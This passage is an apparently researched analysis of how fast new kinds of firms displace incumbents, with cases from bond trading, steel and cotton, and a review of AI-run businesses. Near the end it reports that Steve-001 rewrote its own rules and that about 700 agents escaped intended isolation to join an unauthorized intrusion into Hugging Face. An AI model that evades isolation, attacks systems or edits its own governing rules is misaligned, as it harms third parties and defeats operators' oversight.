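| 2009 | High-frequency trading | 61% |
| A few years later | High-frequency trading | 51% |
| 2014 or later | High-frequency trading | Just over 50% |

Hendershott and colleagues give the first two figures. The next two are estimates by the research firm TABB Group, quoted in WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself*. The last comes from WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, which puts the European share at 24% to 43%.

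The rate of the early rise depends on what "near zero" means. If algorithms had 1% of trading in 1997, s was 0.39 and the takeover time was 11 years. If they had 5%, s was 0.23 and the takeover time was nearly 20 years. The rise from 2007 to 2009 seems even faster, with an s of 0.57, but the 2007 estimate of 33% covers all algorithmic trading, while the 2009 estimate of 61% covers only high-frequency trading. High-frequency trading should be the smaller category, since algorithmic trading also includes the programs that pension funds use to split up large orders, so the increase is probably partly due to poor measurement.

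The SEC found that estimates of high-frequency firms' share of trading varied widely because high-frequency trading had no agreed definition. The share also depends on how it is measured, because every trade has two sides. If high-frequency firms take one side of 50 trades out of 100 and neither side of the rest, they participate in 50% of trades but account for only 25% of all buying and selling. Switching between these measures could make their share appear to halve or double.

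Algorithmic firms' share of trading seems to have leveled off at around half since 2009. Pension funds and individuals still need to buy and sell shares, which limits how far firms that trade between them can displace everyone else. But algorithmic firms have found other business. A rating agency's analysis, reported by Investment Executive, found that they handle a growing number of individuals' orders. In 2025, 27% of US share trading involved payments to brokers for sending orders to a particular firm.

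### Lower trading costs and the race for speed

Algorithmic trading and liquidity both grew in the early 2000s, but one need not have caused the other. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity*, used a change at the NYSE to test whether algorithmic trading increased liquidity. Specialists had updated each stock's published prices by hand. In early 2003 the exchange introduced software that updated them whenever the order book changed, which gave trading programs faster information. Some stocks got the software before others, so the researchers could compare stocks with and without it.

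The researchers couldn't tell which orders came from programs, so they used the number of electronic messages relative to trading volume as a proxy. In the largest stocks, there was one message for every $7,000 of trading in early 2001 and one for every $1,100 by the end of 2005. After the software arrived, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed in large stocks. They found no significant effect in smaller stocks, possibly because the method was less sensitive for them.

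Market makers, the firms posting prices, kept some of the savings. In the 2007 draft, Hendershott and colleagues report that these firms earned more per trade after the change. For example, a market maker might charge 4 cents and lose 3 cents to better-informed traders, leaving 1 cent. If a faster program cuts the loss to 1.5 cents and the charge falls to 3 cents, the customer saves a cent and the market maker keeps half a cent more. Hendershott and colleagues suggest that good algorithms took time and money to build, so the first firms to have them faced little competition.

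Competition did not necessarily pass the remaining profit on to investors. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchanges create a wasteful race for speed by processing orders one at a time in the order they arrive. Suppose two funds hold the same shares and the price of one rises. For a few thousandths of a second, the other is still on sale at the old price, and the first firm to buy it makes a nearly riskless profit at the expense of the trader who posted that price. Traders who post prices must then charge every customer more to cover such losses.

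If rivals copy the fastest firm, a trading opportunity lasts for less time, but one of them still profits from it. The slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describe the available profit as roughly constant, whatever firms spend on speed. For example, ten firms might compete for $100 million a year. If each spends $2 million on speed, together they keep $80 million. If each must spend $9 million to keep up, they keep only $10 million, yet investors are no better off. Falling profits at high-frequency firms would therefore be poor evidence that trading had become cheaper.

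Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and match them all at once, for instance every tenth of a second, so that traders would have to compete on price rather than speed. Their objection to the race for speed is compatible with the findings of Hendershott and colleagues, because a program can do a specialist's job more cheaply while its owner also spends heavily to be a thousandth of a second faster than another program. A forecast based on the firms' total advantage over human traders would include both the lower cost of doing the job and the gains from being faster.

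The comparison also leaves out the specialists' duty to keep trading in bad conditions, which the new firms generally did not have. Larry Leibowitz of NYSE Euronext told an SEC roundtable in 2010 that the market suffered from a lack of traders with such obligations. Customers who compared only everyday prices would not have seen the effect of losing that service until a crisis.

### Why corporate bonds changed more slowly

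A large company may have one main class of share but dozens of bonds, each with its own interest rate and repayment date. Its shares might trade 10,000 times a day, while each of its 40 bonds trades once. A trader who posted a firm price for one of those bonds would wait a day on average for a customer. If bad news arrived in the meantime, a faster trader could sell them the bond at the outdated price. Few traders would take that risk, so a public order book would stay nearly empty and attract no customers. The process that tipped the Bund market therefore can't easily begin.

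The International Capital Market Association's *Evolutionary Change* explains that bond dealers quote a price only when an investor asks for one. A dealer who buys a bond may have to hold it until another customer wants it, which takes capital. Banking rules have made that capital more expensive and reduced dealers' capacity to hold bonds. Better software can find a buyer sooner, but it can't supply the capital a dealer needs to hold the bond until then.

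Electronic trading can still spread in this market without displacing the dealers. If an investor sends the same request to five dealers through a website instead of phoning them, the trade counts as electronic, but a dealer still sets the price and supplies the capital.

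## Displacements that were slow, partial or never happened

Nearly all the best-known displacements succeeded. An average speed calculated from them is too high because it leaves out the new forms that stalled or vanished, an error called survivorship bias. Fisher and Pry's median takeover time of 26 years, for example, comes only from replacements that were already under way. The Dutch and English East India companies also seem less typical when compared with the Portuguese and French ones that failed.

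### How to correct for survivorship bias

An analyst can avoid the bias by sampling new forms at birth, before their outcomes are known. The analyst first defines birth, for example as the first year in which a form has 1% of its market, and then uses records from the time, such as trade directories and censuses, to list every form born in a given period. Finally, the analyst follows all of them for the same number of years, including those that stalled or shrank.

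Suppose this search finds 20 forms, and the analyst follows each for 40 years. Five reach half their market, after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years. Six level off below half, and nine shrink to almost nothing. A typical business history might mention only the five successes.

| | Successful forms only | All 20 forms |
|---|---|---|
| Reached half the market within 20 years | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
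| Reached half the market within 40 years | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Successes per year of observation | 5.0% | 0.7% |

The last row divides the number of successes by the years of observation. The five successful forms took a total of 100 years to reach half, and the other 15 add 40 years each, so the corrected rate is five successes in 700 years. A form that reached 1% only eight years ago would add eight years and no success. The rate would be too high if that form were left out and too low if it were treated as a failure.

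The five successes still show how fast a form spreads if it succeeds. A sensible forecast from this sample would give a new form a 25% chance of reaching half its market within 40 years, and an average time of 20 years if it does. The 25% depends on how much market share a form must have before it is counted. If another 80 forms had appeared without ever reaching 1%, only 5% of all new forms would have succeeded. A forecast should therefore count forms from about the share that the form being forecast has now.

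Adding a few famous failures to a list of successes doesn't remove the bias, because the analyst is still choosing cases by their outcome. So the cases below can't show how often displacement fails, but they help explain what slows or stops it.

### Steel minimills

An integrated steel mill makes iron from ore in a blast furnace, then turns it into steel. A minimill skips the first step by melting scrap in an electric furnace. The first commercial minimill in the United States opened in the late 1950s. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) follows individual steel plants through census records from 1963 to 2002. By 2002, minimills had about half of the market.

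They advanced fastest in hot-rolled bar, a fairly low-quality product used in construction. The rates below are calculated from their share of it.

| Period | Minimills' share of hot-rolled bar | s | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | 24% to 40% | 0.149 | 29 years |
| 1982–97 | 40% to 68% | 0.077 | 57 years |
| 1997–2002 | 68% to 81% | 0.139 | 32 years |
| Whole period | 24% to 81% | 0.104 | 42 years |

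Integrated mills long faced little competition from minimills in sheet steel, which carmakers use. The minimills' electric furnaces could not make steel good enough for any sheet products until the mid-1980s, and minimills still had only about 15% of sheet in 1997. Their share then rose substantially, so a forecaster who assumed they could never compete in sheet would eventually have been wrong, though only after decades.

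Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimate that minimills were 7.5% more productive than integrated mills. If minimills had gained share only as fast as young high-tech factories with the same advantage did in the 1990s, their takeover time would have been about 150 years. They spread faster in steel bar partly because they were cheaper to start. A minimill could be efficient at a much smaller size and needed less capital per unit of output. Plants that opened between 1982 and 1992, most of them minimills, had 20% of the market.

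Integrated mills lasted because their owners had already paid for them. Suppose making a ton of steel in an integrated mill costs $280, plus $60 to recover the cost of building the mill, while a minimill's total cost, including construction, is $310 a ton. Nobody would build another integrated mill, but an existing one is worth running whenever steel sells for more than $280 a ton. If mills last 40 years, their ages are evenly spread and demand is flat, 2.5% of the original capacity wears out each year. Minimills that only replaced worn-out mills would take 32 years to go from 10% to 90% of the market.

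No plant switched technologies, but about 9% of steel firms owned both kinds of plant, and those firms produced 43% of the industry's output.

The minimills' lead also shrank as they spread. Integrated producers' productivity rose by 24% between 1963 and 2002, compared with 10% for minimills, leaving the two groups about equally productive. Much of the integrated producers' improvement came from the closure of weak plants that made bar, after which the stronger sheet producers remained.

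Jobs disappeared much faster than the integrated mills' market share, so using market share to track the effect on workers would badly underestimate it. Steel employment fell from 500,000 in 1960 to 100,000 in 2000, while the country's annual output fell only from 130 million tons to 110 million. Minimills were not the only cause of the job losses, since integrated plants also improved their own methods.

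### French cotton mills

Before spinning machines, French workers spun cotton at home. The machines needed water power and closer supervision, so owners had to bring workers together in mills, and nobody yet knew how best to lay out or manage one. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, compared 340 mills in an 1806 survey with those in a census from around 1840. They could trace only 5% of the early mills to the later date.

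That implies 8.4% of mills closed each year, compared with 4.5% of paper mills and 3.3% of ironworks. Both of those industries also adopted new technology in this period, but they had worked in centralized plants for centuries. The comparison suggests that reorganizing the work was harder than adopting the machines.

Early owners tried mills of up to seven floors and almost every shape from long and narrow to square. Later owners settled on about three floors and a moderately rectangular plan. This evidence comes from 59 mills whose dimensions survive. Large, important mills were more likely to leave records, so early designs were probably more varied than they appear in this sample.

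Owners also had to find a new way to pay workers. Home spinners had earned a fixed amount per piece, but in a mill the machinery set the pace and many people contributed to the same output. Juhász and colleagues cite an estimate that efficient ways of managing labor took two generations to develop. British mills had largely settled on a standard design by around 1830, about sixty years after the first machines.

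Because a badly designed building was expensive to fix, much of the learning happened when new mills replaced old ones. In 1806, mills younger than the median age of three years were 58% more productive than older ones, and newer machines didn't explain the difference. By 1840 young mills had no such advantage. The gap between good and bad mills also narrowed. A mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile in 1806, but only 3.2 times as much in 1840.

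The factory succeeded even though nearly all the early mills failed. A high failure rate among the first firms of a new kind is therefore weak evidence against that kind of firm, and their average productivity may be far below what later firms will achieve.

### Handloom weavers

Mechanized spinning at first created work for people who wove cloth by hand at home, because cheap yarn increased demand for weavers. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reproduces estimates of employment in the British cotton industry.

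| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory weavers | Factories' share of weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | – |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 1.4% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 4.4% |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 56,000 | 19% |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | 26% |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | – |

The log-odds of the factories' share of weavers rose by 0.16 a year from 1813 to 1833, which gives a takeover time of 27 years. But there were as many handloom weavers in 1831 as in 1820, because the whole industry was growing. A count of weavers understates how much of the market factories had taken, because by the mid-1820s a power loom could weave up to 7.5 times as fast as a handloom. If each factory weaver produced 7.5 times as much as a handloom weaver in 1833, factories made 73% of the cloth with 26% of the weavers.

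Falling pay helped the handloom survive. Handloom weavers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and only 99 pence in 1820, while average pay in cotton factories stayed at around 120 pence. Suppose a factory weaver at first produced no more than a handloom weaver, and the machine, building and power cost 60 pence a week. In 1806 a factory could have woven for 180 pence what cost 240 pence by hand. By 1820 its looms would have had to be 1.8 times as fast as a handloom to match the cost of weaving by hand. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, also reports that employers saved almost nothing by using machines for cheap cloth, because handloom weavers' wages were so low. Handlooms also stayed in use for cloth that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion.

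Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for much of the collapse in pay. But fewer than one weaver in twenty worked in a factory in 1820, so power looms can hardly explain the whole fall up to then. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers had grown by 30% since 1806, which probably also pushed pay down. Few weavers could leave the trade, because the region had little other work until the factories expanded in the 1820s. Handloom weaving would have looked secure from employment figures alone, even though weavers had already lost more than half of their income.

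### Divisional management

Under divisional management, a company splits its business into units, each with its own managers and profit target, and a head office monitors the units and decides where to invest. DuPont and General Motors pioneered the system in the 1920s, and large American companies were still adopting it in the 1960s. The system therefore took at least four decades to spread, even though companies could adopt it without new factories or customers.

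Established firms converted to divisional management despite their structural inertia. *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979* (Fligstein 2000) found that companies were more likely to convert if they sold a range of products, if their president came from sales or finance, or if others in their industry had already converted. *The Diffusion of an Administrative Innovation* found that a simple model of how technologies spread also described the spread of divisional management well.

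Early adopters of the divisional structure seem to have earned more from it than late ones. In *Organizational Structure and Economic Performance*, Armour and Teece (1978) studied oil companies from 1955 to 1973. Companies with divisions were more profitable while the structure was spreading, but the difference disappeared once the industry's mix of structures had stabilized.

Competition could explain this. Suppose every company sells a barrel for $10 and spends $9 to produce it. One adopts divisional management, cuts its cost to $8.70 and earns $1.30 a barrel instead of $1. Once its rivals do the same, competition lowers the price to $9.70 and everyone earns $1 again. The system still saves 30 cents a barrel, but the saving now goes to customers. An analyst who compared profits at that point would wrongly conclude that the system had no advantage. Another possible explanation is that the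 early adopters were better managed in other ways.

By the 1960s, companies had reasons besides efficiency to convert. *Late Adoption of the Multidivisional Form by Large United-States Corporations* (Palmer and colleagues, 1993) attributes much of the adoption in that decade to pressure from other organizations and to shared beliefs about how a company should be run. Late adoption is therefore weaker evidence of efficiency than early adoption.

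### The rise and breakup of conglomerates

A conglomerate owns businesses that have little to do with one another. ITT, which began in telephones, bought Avis car rental, Sheraton hotels and the maker of Wonder Bread in the 1960s. A 1950 US law had made it harder for companies to buy their competitors, suppliers or customers, so those that wanted to grow through acquisitions turned to businesses in other industries. Divisional management made this easier, because a newly bought business could become another division.

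Such purchases could also raise the buyer's share price even when they saved nothing. Suppose a conglomerate earns $10 million a year and has 10 million shares, which investors value at $20 each, or 20 times earnings. It issues 5 million new shares to buy a $100 million company that also earns $10 million. The conglomerate now earns $20 million on 15 million shares, so earnings per share have risen from $1 to $1.33. If investors take this for real growth and keep paying 20 times earnings, the share price rises by a third and the next purchase becomes easier.

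In the 1980s the spread of conglomerates reversed, as the legal and financial conditions that had favored them no longer held. Investors often valued a conglomerate at less than its divisions would sell for separately, so a buyer could borrow money to take it over and sell the divisions at a profit. Many went to companies in the same line of business, which antitrust regulators had become more willing to allow. A logistic curve fitted to the conglomerates' rise could not have predicted this decline, because such a curve cannot fall after it levels off.

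### Law partnerships and family farms

Professional rules have protected the law partnership. Most American states bar people who aren't lawyers from owning a law firm, so a company can't raise money from shareholders and use it to take business from partnerships. But England and Wales have allowed outside owners since the early 2010s, and many leading firms there are still partnerships, so ownership rules can't fully explain why partnerships have survived.

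A law firm's most valuable assets are its lawyers and their relationships with clients, and lawyers who leave can take their clients with them. Suppose each partner brings in $1 million of profit a year, and the partners sell 30% of the firm to investors. A partner who joins later gets $700,000 a year and none of the money from the sale, but could earn $1 million at a rival partnership. Selling to investors is worthwhile only if their money makes the firm much more profitable, for instance by paying for technology that does some of the lawyers' work.

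Family farms have survived for a different reason. Farm work changes with the seasons and takes place across large fields, where hired workers are hard to supervise. Family members share in the harvest, so they have a reason to work carefully unsupervised. Where production moved indoors and continued all year, as with chickens, large companies gained much more control. They typically own the birds and the feed, while contract farmers own the sheds.

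The United States had 6.8 million farms in 1935 and 1.9 million in 2022, and families still run the great majority of them. Machinery let one family work far more land, so family farms mostly lost out to other family farms. By contrast, divisional management was a new form that spread while many of the same companies stayed in business. A forecast about which kinds of firm will spread can therefore be a poor guide to what will happen to particular firms.

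### Allowing for obstacles in a forecast

The obstacles in these cases affect a forecast in different ways. Suppose a new kind of firm has 1% of a market and its displacement rate would be 0.20 without any obstacles. The table applies each obstacle separately, using invented sizes for the obstacles.

| Obstacle | Assumed effect | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | s stays at 0.20 | 23 |
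| Long-lived capital, as in steel | The new form gains at most 2.5 percentage points a year | 28 |
| Learning by trial, as in French cotton | Growth starts ten years late | 33 |
| Falling pay at incumbents, as in weaving | The cost advantage halves, and s falls to 0.10 | 46 |
| A protected niche, as in sheet steel before the 1980s | The share can't exceed 40% | Never |

A forecaster with data from only the first few years could easily confuse these obstacles. Growth that starts late, for example, might look like slow growth. Forecasters would therefore do better to look for each obstacle directly, by asking how long incumbents' equipment will last, whether their workers could accept lower pay and which customers the new form can't yet serve.

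Easy imitation isn't in the table because it can help a new form spread faster while slowing the replacement of incumbents. If incumbents can copy the new form within a year or two, it may take over the market quickly, but the newcomers that introduced it may never become large.

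## Whether AI-run firms are more efficient yet

Any estimate of how fast AI-run firms could displace incumbents depends on how much cheaper or better they are, which nobody has yet measured. By December 2026, AI systems had run vending machines, a shop, a café and three small online businesses. People did the physical work and approved or corrected some of the decisions. The financial results are mixed, and none of the trials has compared the full cost of an AI-run business with that of a similar business run by people.

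### Project Vend

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic set up a shop in its San Francisco office with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, acted as the wholesaler and restocked the shelves.

The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and the agent only noted the request. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer was on the staff, the agent said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

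Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better in a second phase. The agent ran on newer models and could see what each item had cost. It also had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

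The agents still needed a lot of human help. People delivered goods, stacked shelves and checked purchases before they went through. They also stepped in when the agents were about to agree to an onion contract that US law forbids. Anthropic's report doesn't give the cost of this help, so the profits don't show whether the shop could have paid for it.

The agents' customers were also unusually keen to trick them. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the system in their newsroom and got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An ordinary shop would have fewer such customers, but it would also lack a team of researchers to help when something went wrong.

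### A shop and a café

Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that it signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge of the shop. *World's first AI store manager*, an episode page on the consumer-technology site Komando.com, gives Luna's budget as $100,000. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

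Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini and manages a Stockholm café with human baristas. Fortune (2026) reports that each of these businesses has a lead agent, with other agents under it for purchasing, logistics and customer messages. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

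Little is known about how much money the shop makes. In *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the shop opened, Luna reported that revenue was growing. That is weak evidence, because a new shop's revenue starts from zero. In September 2026, a Slashdot headline described the shop as having no customers and "losing money fast". The post linked to a local news site's account of a visit.

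The agents made mistakes that raised costs and that a human manager would probably have avoided. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' report that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after forgetting the lateness policy it had written. People reviewed the dismissal and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). The shop can still count as AI-run, because the definition lets people approve major steps, but the hours they spend doing so are part of its costs.

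### Steve-001

The start-up Skyfall AI is testing its system on businesses that already had customers. In July 2026 it planned to spend up to $1 million on a small online business and double that business's revenue within six months, Gizmodo reported. By November its system, Steve-001, was running three businesses.

Skyfall AI says in its press release that Steve-001 had been running two of the three businesses Skyfall had acquired for over two months, and the third for a week. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue at the first had risen by 127.7%. Revenue at the second was still 3% below its level at purchase, though Skyfall says the business had stabilized after five years of falling revenue. The third was too new to judge. Skyfall supplied the revenue figures itself.

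Steve is a group of AI agents that share a model, written in code, of how a business's customers, revenue and costs are related. The agents use it to predict what an action will do, then compare the prediction with the result. The owner sets their goals. Before they act, a set of rules determines whether the action can go ahead, needs the owner's approval or is forbidden. An owner might let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones.

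The revenue growth at the first business is impressive, but it doesn't show that Steve is more efficient than a human manager. A business that raised its monthly revenue from $10,000 to $22,770 by spending an extra $15,000 a month on advertising would be worse off. Skyfall measured the growth over a quarter, so some of it may have come before Steve took over. The second business's results are just as hard to interpret, because owners often sell after a bad spell, and revenue might have stopped falling under any new manager.

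### What a convincing trial would need

The best trial would randomly assign a large number of similar businesses, half to AI management and half to human managers. The number needed depends on how much the businesses' growth varies. In French industry, the standard deviation of firms' yearly growth was about 20 percentage points. With that much variation, a trial would need about 63 businesses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in growth. Growth probably varies more among small online businesses. If their standard deviation were 50 points, each group would need about 390.

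A trial would also have to count everyone's time. In the invented example below, a shop costs $50,000 a month to run, including $5,000 for a manager whom an AI system could replace.

| Monthly cost of AI management | If the engineer's work serves one shop | If it serves 100 shops |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $600 | $600 |
| Owner's approvals (20 hours at $50) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Engineer's repairs and changes (30 hours at $100) | $3,000 | $30 |
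| Total | $4,600 | $1,630 |
| Saving on the manager's cost | 8% | 67% |
| Saving on all the shop's costs | 0.8% | 6.7% |

Counting only the cost of computing would overstate the saving on the manager, putting it at 88%. A small trial that counts every cost could understate the saving, because engineers can often reuse their work across many shops. But even with 100 shops, the total saving is only about 7%, because the shop still has to pay for goods, rent and attendants. That is similar to the advantage of steel minimills over integrated mills. A business whose costs are mostly office work could save far more.

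Finally, the trial would have to last for years, because a difference in closure rates takes that long to show clearly. New firms normally close at a rate of about 13% a year, which leaves half of them open after five years. If AI-run firms closed at 20% a year instead, 96% of them would still be open after two months, compared with 98% of the others. After five years, 33% of the AI-run firms would be open, compared with 50% of the others. If the closed firms' customers went elsewhere, the extra closures would lower the displacement rate by about 0.08.

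### Business simulators

In a simulator, researchers can give every manager the same market and repeat the test cheaply. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by Skyfall's researchers, in which the player runs a theme park. At the easy level, OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model tested, built parks worth only 8.8% as much as those of expert human players. At the medium level, which lasts twice as long and requires players to plan research, the figure was 4.4%.

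The comparison was unequal because the human scores came from an online leaderboard, where people could retry the same park and share strategies, while the models had only the manual. After 100 days of practice, GPT-5's score rose to 6.5% at the medium level but didn't improve at the easy one. The published scores cover only models from 2025.

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested newer models. Each of 16 models ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The models set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with large customers, but couldn't directly see how satisfied customers were. Each model had three attempts, and 25 of the 48 ended in bankruptcy.

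| Manager | Final cash, best attempt | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based program | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |

No other model finished above its starting balance. Each model's best attempt overstates its performance, because an investor can't choose the best outcome afterward. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only $3.8 million because two of its three attempts ended with nothing.

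The rule-based program kept prices fixed and concentrated on a few groups of customers. It had an advantage because the researchers had tried many versions of it in the simulator and reported the best. The test had no human managers, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better than the models. The models were cheap to run, with Claude Fable 5's best attempt costing $265 in computing.

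Success in a simulator may not carry over to a real business. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues note that language models already beat the one human participant in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business. But Chen and colleagues warn that because a language model plays the suppliers, the simulation can reward an agent for making unrealistic promises.

### What AI could save on single tasks

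AI agents are better at some of a firm's tasks than at running the whole firm. Chen and colleagues describe them as increasingly proficient at short, isolated tasks such as software engineering and customer service. Anthropic reports that even in the unprofitable first phase of Project Vend, the agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual products. A firm could therefore save money by giving such tasks to agents while people kept making its main decisions.

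The saving depends on how often the AI succeeds, because each failed attempt adds to the cost of the task. In an invented example, a task takes a person three hours at $100 an hour. An AI attempt costs $20 in computing, plus half an hour of a person's time to check the result. If the attempt fails, the person still has to do the whole task.

| Success rate | Average cost per task | Saving on the person's $300 |
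|---|---|---|
| 25% | $295 | 2% |
| 50% | $220 | 27% |
| 75% | $145 | 52% |

With these costs, AI saves money only if it succeeds more than about 23% of the time. If computing cost $120 an attempt instead of $20, the success rate would have to be above 57%. If employees give AI only the tasks they expect it to manage, the measured success rate can also overstate how well it would do on the rest of their work.

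### Revenue per employee

Founders of AI start-ups often cite revenue per employee as evidence of efficiency. Indie Hackers' *Building an autonomous business and closing in on $1M ARR* reports that Swan AI, which has three founders and a team of AI agents, was close to $1 million in annual recurring revenue after about a year. That is about $330,000 per founder, while their goal was $10 million per employee. The revenue figure comes from the chief executive, who sells AI agents and benefits from the publicity.

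Annual recurring revenue can also exceed what a young firm has earned. Companies commonly calculate it by multiplying the latest month's subscription revenue by 12. A start-up that billed $80,000 in subscriptions last month could report $960,000, even if it had collected only $400,000 over the past year.

Even accurate revenue figures don't account for what a firm buys from others. For example, a firm with three people might have $1 million of revenue and spend $400,000 on AI services and contractors, while a conventional firm with ten people might have $3 million of revenue and spend $500,000 on outside services. The first firm has more revenue per person ($333,000 compared with $300,000), but less per person after paying for those services ($200,000 compared with $250,000).

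Interviews with founders also suffer from survivorship bias, because few people interview the founders of start-ups that have closed. Businesses managed by AI agents are too new to have a five-year survival rate, so a forecaster would have to use the rate for ordinary start-ups.

### A model of competence and coordination

AI can be better than most people at individual tasks and still run a firm badly. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) explains this with an economic model that separates competence from coordination. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others without losing information or pursuing conflicting goals.

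In their main example, a firm with m workers, human or AI, has

output per worker = L · e^(φm/(1+m)) · (1+m)^(y* − 1)

where L is the team's competence, φ measures the gain from dividing up the work, and y* is the team's average coordination. The middle term rises quickly as a small firm grows, then levels off. If y* is below 1, the last term falls as the firm grows, because everyone has more colleagues to keep up with.

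The best size is the one with the highest output per worker. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to m to zero gives

φ/(1+m)² = (1 − y*)/(1+m)

and therefore

m* = φ/(1 − y*) − 1

If φ is 7/4 and y* is 3/4, the best size is 7 − 1, or six workers. Better coordination changes the best size a great deal, but greater competence only raises output per worker, because the equation no longer contains L.

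| Coordination (y*) | Best size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |

### Why a human team can beat a more competent AI

The example has two tasks, coding and writing, and L is the harmonic mean of the team's average skill at each. A harmonic mean gives extra weight to the weaker skill, since good code is of little use if nobody can explain the product. A coder with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing has an L of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, as does a writer with those scores swapped.

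A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its L is 5. Six coders produce 5.0 units each, but three coders and three writers produce 13.8 each. An AI system with a skill of 3 at both tasks would have an L of 3, higher than that of any of these people working alone. But its copies would all have the same weaknesses, so a team of them would also have an L of 3. Six copies that coordinated as well as the people do would produce only 8.3 units each.

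In Project Vend, a small real-world case, the AI shopkeeper and its AI chief executive ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. An agent with special tools for designing merchandise was more useful, partly because it had a clearly separate job. Imas and colleagues allow only one type of AI in their main model, but a real firm could combine different AI models or specialized agents, which would weaken the human team's advantage.

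Higher output also doesn't guarantee lower costs. The AI copies produce 60% as much as the people, so they cost less per unit of output if a copy costs less than 60% as much as a worker. If a worker costs $400 a day and a copy $40, the AI team produces six times as much for the same money.

### When coordination passes 1

When y* is above 1, a firm has no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as it grows. Going from 100 AI copies to 10,000 raises output per copy by 28% if y* is 1.05, but lowers it by 19% if y* is 0.95. In the model, when y* for AI passes 1 and the market is large enough, a single AI firm ends up with nearly all of the market. Firms run by people can survive in small markets, where a giant firm couldn't sell enough to benefit from its size.

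AI firms can also overtake human ones before that point. In another example, an AI system has a skill of 4 at both tasks, below the human team's 5, and each copy costs as much as a worker. When its coordination improves to about 0.85, its output per copy reaches that of the human team. AI-only firms then become cheaper, and all 12 human specialists lose their jobs at once. If competence instead improves inside firms that employ both people and AI, human employment in the model falls gradually.

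Imas and colleagues stress that these scenarios are not forecasts. The scenarios follow from the model's assumptions, and the model has no dates. It also does not give a value of y* for any real AI system, which someone would have to measure.

Current agents seem to coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite research in which adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning tasks by 39% to 70%. At one of Skyfall's businesses, two agents kept passing a website update back and forth, and one of them lacked the access to make it. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

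Agents can also work together on something their owner doesn't want. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages during cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination because the agents were not carrying out their assigned tasks.

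## Estimating how fast AI-run firms could spread

Nobody has measured how much cheaper AI-run firms are to operate, so a forecast of their spread has to start from how fast earlier kinds of firms displaced incumbents. Those speeds vary widely.

| New form | Market and measure | s | Takeover time | Main channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic exchange | German bond futures traded, 1991–98 | 0.62 | 7 years | Growth, as traders switched exchanges |
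| Rivals of the New York Stock Exchange | Trading in its listed shares, 2005–09 | 0.51 | 9 years | Growth, after a change in the rules |
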